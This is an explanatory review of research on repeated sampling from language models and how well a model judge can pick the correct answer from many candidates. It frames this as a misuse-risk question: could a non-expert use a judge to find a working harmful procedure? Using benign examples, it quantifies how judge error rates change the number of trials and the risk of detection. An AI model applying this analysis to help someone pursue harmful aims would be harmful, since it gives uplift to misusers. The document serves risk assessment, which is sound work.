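# Can a second AI model pick out the dangerous answer that works?

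## Why producing a correct answer is not the same as being able to use it

Repeated sampling means putting one question to a language model many times and keeping every answer. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, so a question it usually gets wrong may still yield a correct answer on a few attempts. The chance that at least one of N answers, or candidates, is correct is called coverage, or pass@N. Even when coverage is high, the person holding the candidates still has to find the correct one. That step matters for assessing the risk of AI misuse. A person who wants a harmful result but lacks the expertise to check the answers (a misuser) might use a second language model as a judge to score or rank the candidates.

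Suppose a student asks a model 20 times for the pH of a 0.10 molar solution of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Two of the answers are 2.9, which is right. Eleven are 1.0, the result of assuming that every molecule of the acid splits apart in water, which happens only with strong acids. The other seven are wrong and all different. If the student picks an answer at random, the chance of being right is one in ten, and the most common answer is wrong. A chemistry teacher who read a few lines of working would see the mistake in the eleven at once.

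The selection gap is the difference between coverage, which is the chance that at least one candidate is correct, and the accuracy of the candidate someone chooses. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, 20 attempts give a coverage of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A candidate picked at random still has a 10% chance of being right, so the gap is about 78 percentage points.

### Coverage rises and selection stalls

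The best-known measurement of this gap is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems in the MATH benchmark from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 answers each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. The paper also tested three ways of choosing one answer without knowing the solution: taking the most common final answer (majority voting), taking the answer that scored highest with a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), and taking a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. The paper's plots show all three levelling off before 100 answers, although its abstract puts the point more loosely at several hundred.

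Those models and their percentages are long out of date, but one detail of the study still bears on what a judge could do. A correct final answer might have been a lucky guess at the end of nonsense, and then nobody could have told it from a wrong one by reading it. Brown and colleagues therefore read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to easier, grade-school problems, and found more than 90% of them sound. So the correct candidates did contain something a good reader could notice, although voting and the reward model failed to use it.

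### Why a vote can go wrong with more answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, assumes that correct attempts agree with each other while mistakes scatter. Where that holds, voting works well, and the correct answer can win with far less than half the votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains what happens where it does not. A model gives each possible answer to a question with some fixed probability. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches that probability, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. The vote's accuracy on the question therefore approaches 100% if that answer is correct, but falls towards zero if it is wrong, even as coverage climbs towards 100%. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct.

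On the vinegar question, for example, suppose the model gives the right pH with probability 0.10, the popular wrong one with probability 0.55, and each of the seven other wrong values with probability 0.05. A single answer is right 10% of the time. A vote among three answers, with ties broken at random, is right about 8% of the time, and a vote among 20 is right less than 1% of the time. Coverage, the chance that at least one answer is right, rises from 10% with one answer to 27% with three and 88% with 20.

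Hard science questions often follow this pattern, at least for small models. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, a vote over all 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer. Voting hurt accuracy most often in chemistry, on 66.7% of questions for Qwen and 68.8% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly (from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen) because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Strong agreement was also a poor sign of correctness. In the group of questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

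Neither of those models had training in long step-by-step reasoning, which has two opposing effects. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, using five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were correct dropped from 36.9% to 13.6%. So a vote among a reasoning model's attempts gives a wrong answer on fewer questions, but when it does, that answer tends to have a larger share of the votes, and a novice who relies on agreement in place of knowledge gets no warning that it is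 wrong.

### How often the correct answer is there to find

A judge can correct a wrong majority vote only if at least one of the candidate answers is correct. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens using three open-weight reasoning models and 150 competition-mathematics questions, with 16 answers per question. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and a correct answer was present in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the remaining 57% or so, even a perfect judge could not have picked a correct answer.

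Other measurements put the share higher. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) call this a wrong-majority failure and give an example in which the correct answer lost by 4 votes to 18. When they ran Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems, the correct answer was the runner-up in half of the failed votes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap for a Qwen model on trivia questions, which require recalling a fact. It used a probe that reads the model's internal activations to select an answer. The probe fell short of coverage by 2.4 points with two sampled answers and by 10.1 points with 32.

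| Source | Task and model | Answers per question | Vote correct | Correct answer present | Present when the vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Zhang | Competition mathematics, three open-weight reasoning models | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% | 43% |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* | TriviaQA, a Qwen model | 32 | 77.1% | 87.9% | 47% |
| Cai and colleagues | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 24 | 94.5% | at least 97.9% | at least 61% |
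| Bay and Yearick | MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 45% | 88% | 78% |

Ma and Zhang report the 43% figure, and the other figures in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it. Cai and colleagues' figure is marked "at least" because they counted only the three most popular answers. The tasks and models differ too much to show a clear trend, but the highest share comes from a very small model with 256 attempts, as one would expect, since more attempts produce more rare correct answers.

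A judge may have much less to choose between when the model is stronger. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models that miss a question on the American law-school admission test usually give the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, tested Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA Diamond and found that all five candidate answers agreed in 87.54% of cases. A perfect selector would have added only 3.03 points to the accuracy of the first answer. A misuser with a strong model would need a judge less often, because the first answer is more often right, but the judge would also have fewer failures to repair. It is uncertain how far these results apply to open-ended work. A multiple-choice question allows four or five answers, while a written laboratory procedure can go wrong in a great many places. No two attempts at a procedure will match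 word for word, so simple majority voting cannot be used until someone decides which procedures count as the same.

### Fields with an automatic check and fields without one

In some fields the selection gap nearly closes because answers can be checked automatically. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a programmer can run a candidate program against tests. Brown and colleagues had a model attempt real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects up to 250 times each. The share with at least one solution that passed the project's tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. A programmer who has those tests can find the passing solutions and so benefit from the full increase. But tests are imperfect, and for 11.3% of the problems the test suite gave different verdicts on the same code from one run to the next.

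Hu compared tests with model judges as ways to choose among the same five programs for each of about a thousand competition problems. The first program was correct 72.33% of the time, and at least one of the five was correct 84.07% of the time. Choosing with the problem's public tests picked a correct program 80.47% of the time. Two language models that chose by reading the programs reached 74.31% and 75.83%. The better model replaced 199 wrong programs with right ones but also replaced 98 right ones with wrong ones, while the public tests never replaced a right program with a wrong one.

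Model judges do not always perform this poorly. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each of 500 software repairs. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the repairs, and for 79.0%, at least one of the eight attempts worked. When model judges chose among the attempts without seeing the tests used for scoring, the success rate was 76.4%, more than three quarters of the way from 67.0% to 79.0%.

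The same paper proves that high coverage cannot produce such a result on its own. If a task has many possible answers, all good except one, and a model gives each equally often, nearly every candidate will be good. But the mix of candidates looks the same whichever answer is bad, so a selector needs information from outside the samples to identify it. In a further experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and gave the judge access to the surrounding code, which raised its share of the available gain from 24% to 40%. A judge in biology or chemistry has no repository to consult, so it must rely on its existing knowledge and whatever documents it can read.

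### The misuser's position

An expert in biology or chemistry can read the candidates and discard most of the bad ones, but a novice cannot, and searching the web helps surprisingly little. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the figures for GPQA, the larger set of 448 questions from which the Diamond questions come. People with or near a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%. Highly skilled people from outside it scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which checks benchmarks for faulty answer keys, takes GPQA's keys as correct because the subject matter "prevents reliable non-expert adjudication".

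The candidates then have to be tested, which is slow and expensive. Suppose someone has 20 recipes for growing a large sugar crystal, two of which work. Testing them in random order will take seven trials on average to reach a working one, at perhaps a week each. A failed experiment also uses up materials, whereas a wrong program fails in a second and costs nothing. A beginner may not know whether the recipe or the handling was at fault, and so may reject a good recipe. A misuser also has to keep the work secret, and each extra purchase or week gives other people a chance to notice. A judge that moved a working candidate to the top of the list would save most of those trials.

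Whether a judge model can replace the missing expert depends on how often it errs and on what untrained people can do with its verdicts. The error rate matters because wrong candidate answers may far outnumber right ones.

Two more familiar uses of model judges are easy to confuse with this one. AI developers use judges to block a model's harmful outputs. Such a judge has to decide whether a text is dangerous to release, and it can do that well even if it can't tell whether the procedure in the text would work. Evaluators also use judges to grade a model's answers for safety reports, often giving the judge a reference answer or rubric that an expert wrote beforehand. Comparing an answer with such a key is much easier than judging it unaided. A misuser has no key, and would hardly need the judge if they had one, so a grader's high accuracy in a safety report is weak evidence of how well the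 same model would choose without a key.

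## The arithmetic of choosing with an imperfect judge

A person can use a judge to choose among candidate answers in two ways. The judge can accept or reject each candidate, and the person then picks any accepted one. Or the judge can score all the candidates, and the person picks the one with the highest score. Extra candidates soon stop helping with the first method, but they can keep helping with the second.

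### Accepting and rejecting

Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct. Let t be the judge's true acceptance rate, the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and f its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A candidate is correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The judge's precision, meaning the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is therefore:

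precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are correct, and the judge accepts 80 of them. It also accepts 270 of the 900 wrong ones. A random pick from the 350 accepted answers is therefore correct 23% of the time. If the judge accepted only 5% of wrong answers, 45 of them would get through, and 80 of the 125 accepted answers, or 64%, would be correct.

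The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. With 10,000 answers, every count in the example is ten times larger and the precision is the same. More sampling helps only by making it less likely that the judge rejects everything. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct answer after N candidates, and counts it as a failure if the judge accepts none. Writing s for the chance that the judge accepts a candidate, which is tp + f(1 − p), the formula is:

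success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The part in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate. The formula holds because, if we put the candidates in random order and take the first one the judge accepts, its chance of being correct is the precision, wherever it falls in the order. As N grows, the bracketed part approaches 1 and success approaches the precision, but never exceeds it.

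The table applies the formula to p = 0.10 and t = 0.80, with coverage alongside for comparison.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, f = 0.30 | Success, f = 0.05 | Success, f = 0.01 | Success, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% | 31% | 33% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 23% | 60% | 76% | 81% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 23% | 64% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers does nearly as well as one that accepts none when there are five candidates, but it is 36 points behind when there are 100. The judge that accepts 30% gains almost nothing after the fifth candidate. An evaluator who tested judges on only a few candidates would therefore miss most of the difference between them. Forecasting from coverage alone is also unreliable. Iyengar predicted success by extending a coverage curve, which amounts to assuming a perfect judge, and the predictions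 were off by 6 to 24 points for real checkers.

In the first row, the judge makes the results slightly worse because it sometimes rejects the only answer when that answer is correct. The same thing happened with real software repairs, where filtering one attempt per problem through a language model lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Why the false acceptance rate matters most

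When correct answers are rare, precision depends far more on f than on t. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are the original odds multiplied by t/f. At p = 0.10, the original odds are 1 to 9. The judge with f = 0.05 multiplies them by 16, giving odds of 16 to 9, or a precision of 64%. The judge with f = 0.30 multiplies them by only 2.7. Raising that judge's true acceptance rate from 80% to 100% would raise its precision from 23% to 27%, while halving its false acceptance rate would raise it to 37%. For the same reason, doctors who screen healthy people for a rare disease can find that most positive results are false even when the test is good.

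The rarer correct answers are, the stricter the judge must be. If only 1% of candidates are correct, the judge with f = 0.05 has a precision of 14%. To reach 50%, it would have to accept fewer than 0.8% of wrong candidates. Rejecting a correct candidate does much less damage than accepting a wrong one, because the person can ask for more candidates until another correct one appears. When the judge accepts a wrong candidate, the person can't tell it from a correct one and stops searching. With 20 candidates, f = 0.05 and 10% of candidates correct, the person ends up with a correct answer 60% of the time, a wrong answer that the judge accepted 33% of the time, and no answer 7% of the time.

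The formula assumes that candidates are independent of each other, and Iyengar notes that it does not cover duplicated or nearly duplicated answers. Real mistakes do repeat. On the vinegar question, the popular wrong pH had a probability of 0.55. Suppose a judge always accepts that answer and rejects every other wrong one. Its false acceptance rate on the question is then 61%, and its precision is 13%, however well it does on other questions. A rate averaged over a whole benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to the one question that somebody wants answered. (Different models may also fall for the same wrong answer, so a second judge does not always help.)

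### How often model judges accept wrong answers

Measured rates for model judges vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train models by reinforcement learning. Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting correct answers that appear in an unexpected form, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong answers. The table gives rates from the review and one that Iyengar calculated from the published verdicts of eight model judges. The last column applies the precision formula to each judge on a question where 10% of candidates are correct.

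| Judge and task | Source | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Precision if 10% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, competition mathematics | Iyengar | 50.7% | 93.1% | 17% |
| A language model, competition mathematics | Gupta and Joshi | 33.6% | 83.8% | 22% |
| A weak judge with a science rubric | Gupta and Joshi | 19.8% | 95.6% | 35% |
| A weak judge with a medical rubric | Gupta and Joshi | 10.3% | 93.2% | 50% |
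| A reward model, AceMath-7B-RM | Gupta and Joshi | 2.0% | 60.8% | 77% |

The two rubric rows probably overstate how accurate a misuser's judge would be. In those studies the judge had a marking scheme, which a misuser would lack, and the researchers counted its errors by comparing its verdicts with those of a panel of frontier models, so they missed any mistake the judge shared with the whole panel. The reward model's 2.0% may not hold in real use, because researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting correct ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The eight judges in the first row were older models assessing answers from Llama-3.1-70B, and newer judges may well do better on the same problems.

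Even so, the last row shows that a judge's average accuracy is much less informative for a risk assessment than its separate error rates on right and wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM rejects almost four in ten correct answers, but with 20 candidates, of which 10% are correct on average, it would still lead to a correct answer 62% of the time, compared with 22% for the language model in the second row.

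When a judge gives scores, t and f depend on the score required for acceptance. Raising that threshold lowers both, and the ROC curve traces this trade-off. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage and the ROC curve together determine how far selection falls short of the best possible result. According to a theoretical analysis that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the best accuracy that sampling can reach depends on the strict end of the curve, where the judge accepts hardly any wrong answers, and tests with few samples cannot predict that accuracy.

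### Ranking the candidates

With ranking, what matters is how closely the judge's scores follow the true quality of the candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple rule for an idealised case. They measure quality and score in standard deviations from the average, so that a random pick has an expected quality of zero, and they write ρ for the correlation between the two. If someone takes the highest-scoring of N candidates, then:

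expected quality of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

The proof splits each candidate's quality into two parts: ρ (the correlation between score and quality) times its score, and a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing by score favors candidates with a high first part but doesn't affect the remainder, which contributes nothing on average. A perfect judge, with a correlation of 1, therefore captures the full benefit of sampling, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 captures half of it, however many candidates there are.

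The expected highest score grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.9 standard deviations for 20 to 2.5 for 100. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gains 0.93 standard deviations from 20 candidates and 1.25 from 100. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 gains 1.31 from 20, so raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 helps slightly more than having five times as many candidates.

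The rule assumes that the candidates are independent and that quality and score together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It also describes average quality, and a procedure that is better than average may still not work. If only the best tenth of candidates work, then under the same assumptions the top-ranked of 20 works about 35% of the time when the correlation is 0.5 and about 51% when it is 0.7. With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the top-ranked candidate works about 49% of the time.

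In this idealised case there is no ceiling below 100%, because the highest scores become more and more reliable. Real judges often give coarse scores, which brings back a ceiling. Iyengar proves that success approaches the precision of the top score band. If a judge marks out of ten and gives full marks to many wrong answers, more sampling only produces more of them. Ranking can therefore be better or worse than accepting and rejecting. On competition mathematics, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a set of weak judges succeeded 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the same combined score succeeded only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single verdict per candidate.

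*UniScale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between its verifier's scores and correctness, measured across 105,840 answers to 210 questions. A correct answer outscored a wrong one about 81% of the time. But someone choosing among answers to one question needs a judge that can tell those answers apart, and comparisons across different questions can overstate that ability. A judge may give higher scores to all the answers to an easy question without being able to distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones. In Iyengar's software data, a correct attempt outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different problems, but 75% of the time when both came from the same problem.

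Reddy M and Karmakar also tested their rule outside the idealised case, where it overestimated the quality of the picks in one test and underestimated it in another. In an artificial programming task with 4,096 candidates, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 picked programs only 32% as good as a perfect judge's picks. When real Claude models judged 32 real programs per problem, the correlation was about 0.12, but the picks were 74% as good as a perfect judge's. These picks scored well partly because many of the programs were good to begin with, so a random pick would also have scored well above zero. Reddy M and Karmakar repaired the rule by measuring how well the judge's ordering agrees with the true ordering, because only the order of the scores affects the choice. On the 21 programming problems they used to check it, the repaired rule predicted the quality of the picks with a median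 error of about 4%.

The same experiments show that a judge can fall further short of a perfect judge when it has more candidates to choose from. The weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved 84% of a perfect judge's result with two candidates but 73% with 32. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be chance. Nobody had tried to deceive the judges in these runs, but the 32 ordinary attempts sometimes included one that looked much better than it was. On 13% of the problems where the attempts differed in quality, the weaker judge gave at least 0.8 out of 1 to a program whose true score was 0.2 or less.

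### What unit tests show about weak generators

The most detailed study of how false acceptances limit repeated sampling used program tests, not model judges. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The few tests that come with each task served as the imperfect judge. To check whether a program was really correct, they used much larger test sets that later researchers had written for the same tasks. For most models, the study used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

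When a weaker model wrote the programs, a larger share of those that passed the small test sets were wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. Several models were in that position relative to GPT-4o, the strongest in the study. Most of the effect came from tasks whose small test sets were poor.

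Iyengar seems to report the opposite, that wrong programs from stronger generators pass fixed tests more often. The two results can both be true because the papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program. With those values of f, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

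Model judges may follow the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker generators, but only 17% from stronger ones. The same judge also rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. A misuser's question may well be hard enough that even a strong model is usually wrong. A judge that rejected only 17% of wrong answers would barely help there. If 10% of the model's answers were right and the judge accepted all of those, the chance that an accepted answer was right would still be only 12%.

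Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for using a wrong program. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests (a false pass) lost a set number of points, and finding no passing program scored zero. Running the models carried no penalty, so the only reason to stop was the risk of a false pass. The best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was 4 points, it was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. In a theoretical model that used values from the data, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every generator once the penalty reached 10 points.

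Stopping early helps because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In the theoretical model for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator gets those right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets those right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program that passes is therefore right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. If the first program fails the tests, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, so a later pass is much less likely to be correct. With these values, someone who loses as much from a false pass as they gain from a correct program should stop after two attempts. They should stop after one if the loss is twice the gain, and should not start if it is more than about five times the gain.

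The exact numbers will not carry over to other fields. The tests in this study almost never rejected a correct program, while model judges often reject correct answers. For some generators, such as Code Llama, false passes increased much more slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher. But the ceiling applies in any field whenever a judge sometimes accepts wrong answers and the person chooses among the accepted ones without checking further.

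### What a wrong choice costs a misuser

How much a wrong candidate sets back a misuser depends on whether they can try again. Suppose the person growing sugar crystals has a large supply of recipes, one in ten of which works, and each trial takes a week. Finding a working recipe takes ten trials on average if the grower picks at random, about 4.4 if they test only recipes accepted by the judge with f = 0.30, and about 1.6 with f = 0.05. The judge with f = 0.30 is wrong in 77% of its picks but still saves the grower more than half of the trials. A low success rate on the first pick is therefore not much reassurance if failed trials take little time or money and are easy to hide.

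The calculation changes if one failure could end the whole effort, for example because an unusual purchase or an accident brings in the police. A single trial is then worth making only if precision times the value of success is greater than the chance of failure times the loss from failure. With a precision of 23%, the value of success has to be more than 3.4 times the loss from failure. With a precision of 64%, it has to be only more than 0.56 times that loss. A better judge can therefore lead a cautious person to try, as well as save time for someone who would have tried anyway. Stroebl and colleagues offer no evidence on which ratio of value to loss applies in real life, and it must vary a great deal among people with harmful aims.

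A beginner also learns less from a failure than these sums suggest. Suppose the crystal grower carries out a good recipe correctly only half the time. If a recipe from the judge with 64% precision fails once, there is still a 47% chance that it was good, so repeating it is reasonable. If the recipe came from the judge with 23% precision, the chance is 13%, and it would be better to move on. But a beginner has no reference answers for measuring the judge's precision, so they can't tell which situation they are in. Someone who trusts the judge too much will waste weeks on bad recipes, and may also attempt something they would have avoided if they had known the odds.

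## Whether a model can check answers better than it can produce them

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, so people often expect model judges to work well. A Sudoku, for example, takes perhaps half an hour to solve and a minute to check. If language models had the same advantage on technical questions, a misuser could use a model, or a similar one, to pick out the correct answer from those it had given. Models do have this advantage on some questions, but on others, checking an answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it.

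### How to measure the difference

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them, which they call the generation-verification gap. They have a model answer a question many times and score each of its own answers, then discard the low-scoring answers or give them less weight. The gap is the change in accuracy from the original set, and it is negative if the model tends to prefer its wrong answers.

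For a judge that accepts or rejects, the gap on one question is the judge's precision minus p, the share of answers that were correct to begin with. (The same subtraction for any judge, whether or not it wrote the answers, gives the verifier gain.) With the earlier formula for precision, this becomes:

gap = p × (1 − p) × (t − f) / s

The gap is positive only if the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers (t) than of wrong ones (f). It is zero when the answers to a question are all wrong (p = 0) or all right (p = 1), since no filter can help in those cases. The judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gap of 13 points when 10% of the answers are correct.

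A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from checking its answers. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap. They divide the gain on each question by the room for improvement, 1 − p, and average the results. In the example, a gain of 13 points out of a possible 90 is a relative gap of 14%.

They sampled 128 answers per question from more than 20 models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model check each answer once. All were base models, which have not had later training to follow instructions. In the simplest check, the model labelled an answer correct or incorrect, and the probability it gave to "correct" was the score. In another, it wrote a short justification before giving a mark out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs.

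### What the models gained in 2024

The table gives the accuracy of four Qwen-2 models before filtering, with the change after filtering in brackets. The column headings give each model's number of parameters.

| Task | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2% (+0.6) | 48.8% (+2.8) | 76.4% (+2.0) | 81.7% (+2.1) |
| Sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid | 0.7% (−0.1) | 0.6% (0.0) | 2.1% (−0.1) | 8.8% (+17.0) |
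| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 6.5% (−0.1) | 13.9% (0.0) | 29.1% (+0.8) | 41.5% (+0.3) |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve their answers in mathematics by checking them, and name three examples. However, two of the three gained 0.2 to 0.7 points when they wrote justifications, and more than 2 points under some settings of the one-word check. But the one-word check was erratic, and one setting lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 5.6 points. The medium-sized and large models always gained when they wrote justifications.

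The relative gap grew with training computation, at least when the models scored answers out of ten. For Llama-2 it rose from 0.4% at 7 billion parameters to 1.8% at 13 billion and 12.2% at 70 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because larger models leave fewer errors to remove. The growth in the relative gap may not hold for current judges, nearly all of which have instruction training. Song and colleagues tested three families of instruction-trained models and found this growth in only one. Later studies found that newer reasoning models gain little from checking themselves.

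They also paired checkers with answer-writing models of different sizes. The gap was larger when a larger model checked the same answers. It shrank when the checker stayed the same and the model writing the answers grew, which fits the earlier evidence that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch.

Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy on Sudoku from 8.8% to 25.8%. But only three of the five base models with at least 70 billion parameters improved, and the other two got slightly worse. Sudoku has few rules, but they are of little use to a model that can't apply them reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data for most of the models included many worked checks of mathematics but few of Sudoku.

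Another of their experiments bears on questions that a model usually gets wrong. They repeatedly retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own filtered answers. Accuracy on a single attempt improved, but coverage over many attempts fell, which suggests that the filter kept common wrong answers and discarded rare correct ones. Coverage also fell when a 72-billion-parameter model did the filtering, but not when the researchers filtered using the known correct answers. A misuser with a hard question would be looking for such a rare correct answer.

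### Why the kind of question matters

Checking a 4-by-4 Sudoku means making sure that each of its four rows, four columns and four blocks contains the numbers 1 to 4. Solving one may require trying many combinations, and for larger grids the work of solving grows far faster than the work of checking. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this a computational gap. They distinguish it from a factual gap, where a model can recognise a fact it fails to produce, and an aesthetic gap, where a model can prefer good writing it could not have written.

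There are no rules for checking a factual answer, so a checker has to know the fact or something closely related. Suppose the question is how much sugar dissolves in a litre of water at room temperature, and the candidate answers are two kilograms, which is about right, and 360 grams, which is the figure for table salt. A checker can't tell which is correct from the numbers alone, but it could if it knew how much sugar goes into a thick syrup. Song and colleagues explain their trivia results by saying that a model can answer if its training covered the fact, and that checking adds little information.

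### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People can often recognize a name in a list that they could not recall unprompted. Davidson and colleagues tested whether language models show the same difference. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and stated each one in ten differently worded sentences. They trained eight open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the training data, they tested whether the models could supply the missing half of each fact, accept a correct statement of it and reject a wrong one.

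All eight models learned to check the invented facts before they could produce them. In most, the gap closed with further training, although one of the smaller models never caught up. The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. The models' ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact with a new one. The models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge may therefore approve a technical value that later work has corrected.

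To see whether much larger models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues asked the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also asked the models to judge whether the true value and a slightly altered one were correct for each fact. With low reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 produced the right value 45% of the time on average. It accepted 82% of the true values and 36% of the altered ones, so its judgments were right 73% of the time on average. The gap between 73% and 45% overstates the model's advantage at checking, because guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a closing price. But the model still checked answers much better than guessing would, since guessing would accept true and altered values equally often.

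The difference between the models' ability to check a fact and their ability to produce it depended on how widely people had written about it. The models could both produce and check recent closing prices, but could do neither for old lottery numbers. Basketball scores from around 2013 fell in between. GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

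### How far the two results conflict

Davidson and colleagues supplied a correct value for every fact, including facts the model could never have produced, while filtering, as Song and colleagues did it, works only on answers the model did produce. Suppose GPT 5.4 gave the right basketball score on half its attempts at every game, and judged its own answers as well as it judged the altered scores. By the formula for the gap, filtering would then raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it instead always gave the right score for half the games and never for the rest, its average would still be 50%, and its error rates as a judge could be the same. But filtering would gain nothing, because the answers to any one game would be all correct or all wrong.

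Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the sampled ones and ranked them all with a probe of the model's internal activations. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it, so the models held some knowledge that repeated sampling did not bring out.

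When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than with the model's default answer. That is a small improvement for so many attempts. Unlike an ordinary judge, the probe had been trained on questions with known answers, and it ranked candidates better than the model's own true-or-false judgments did.

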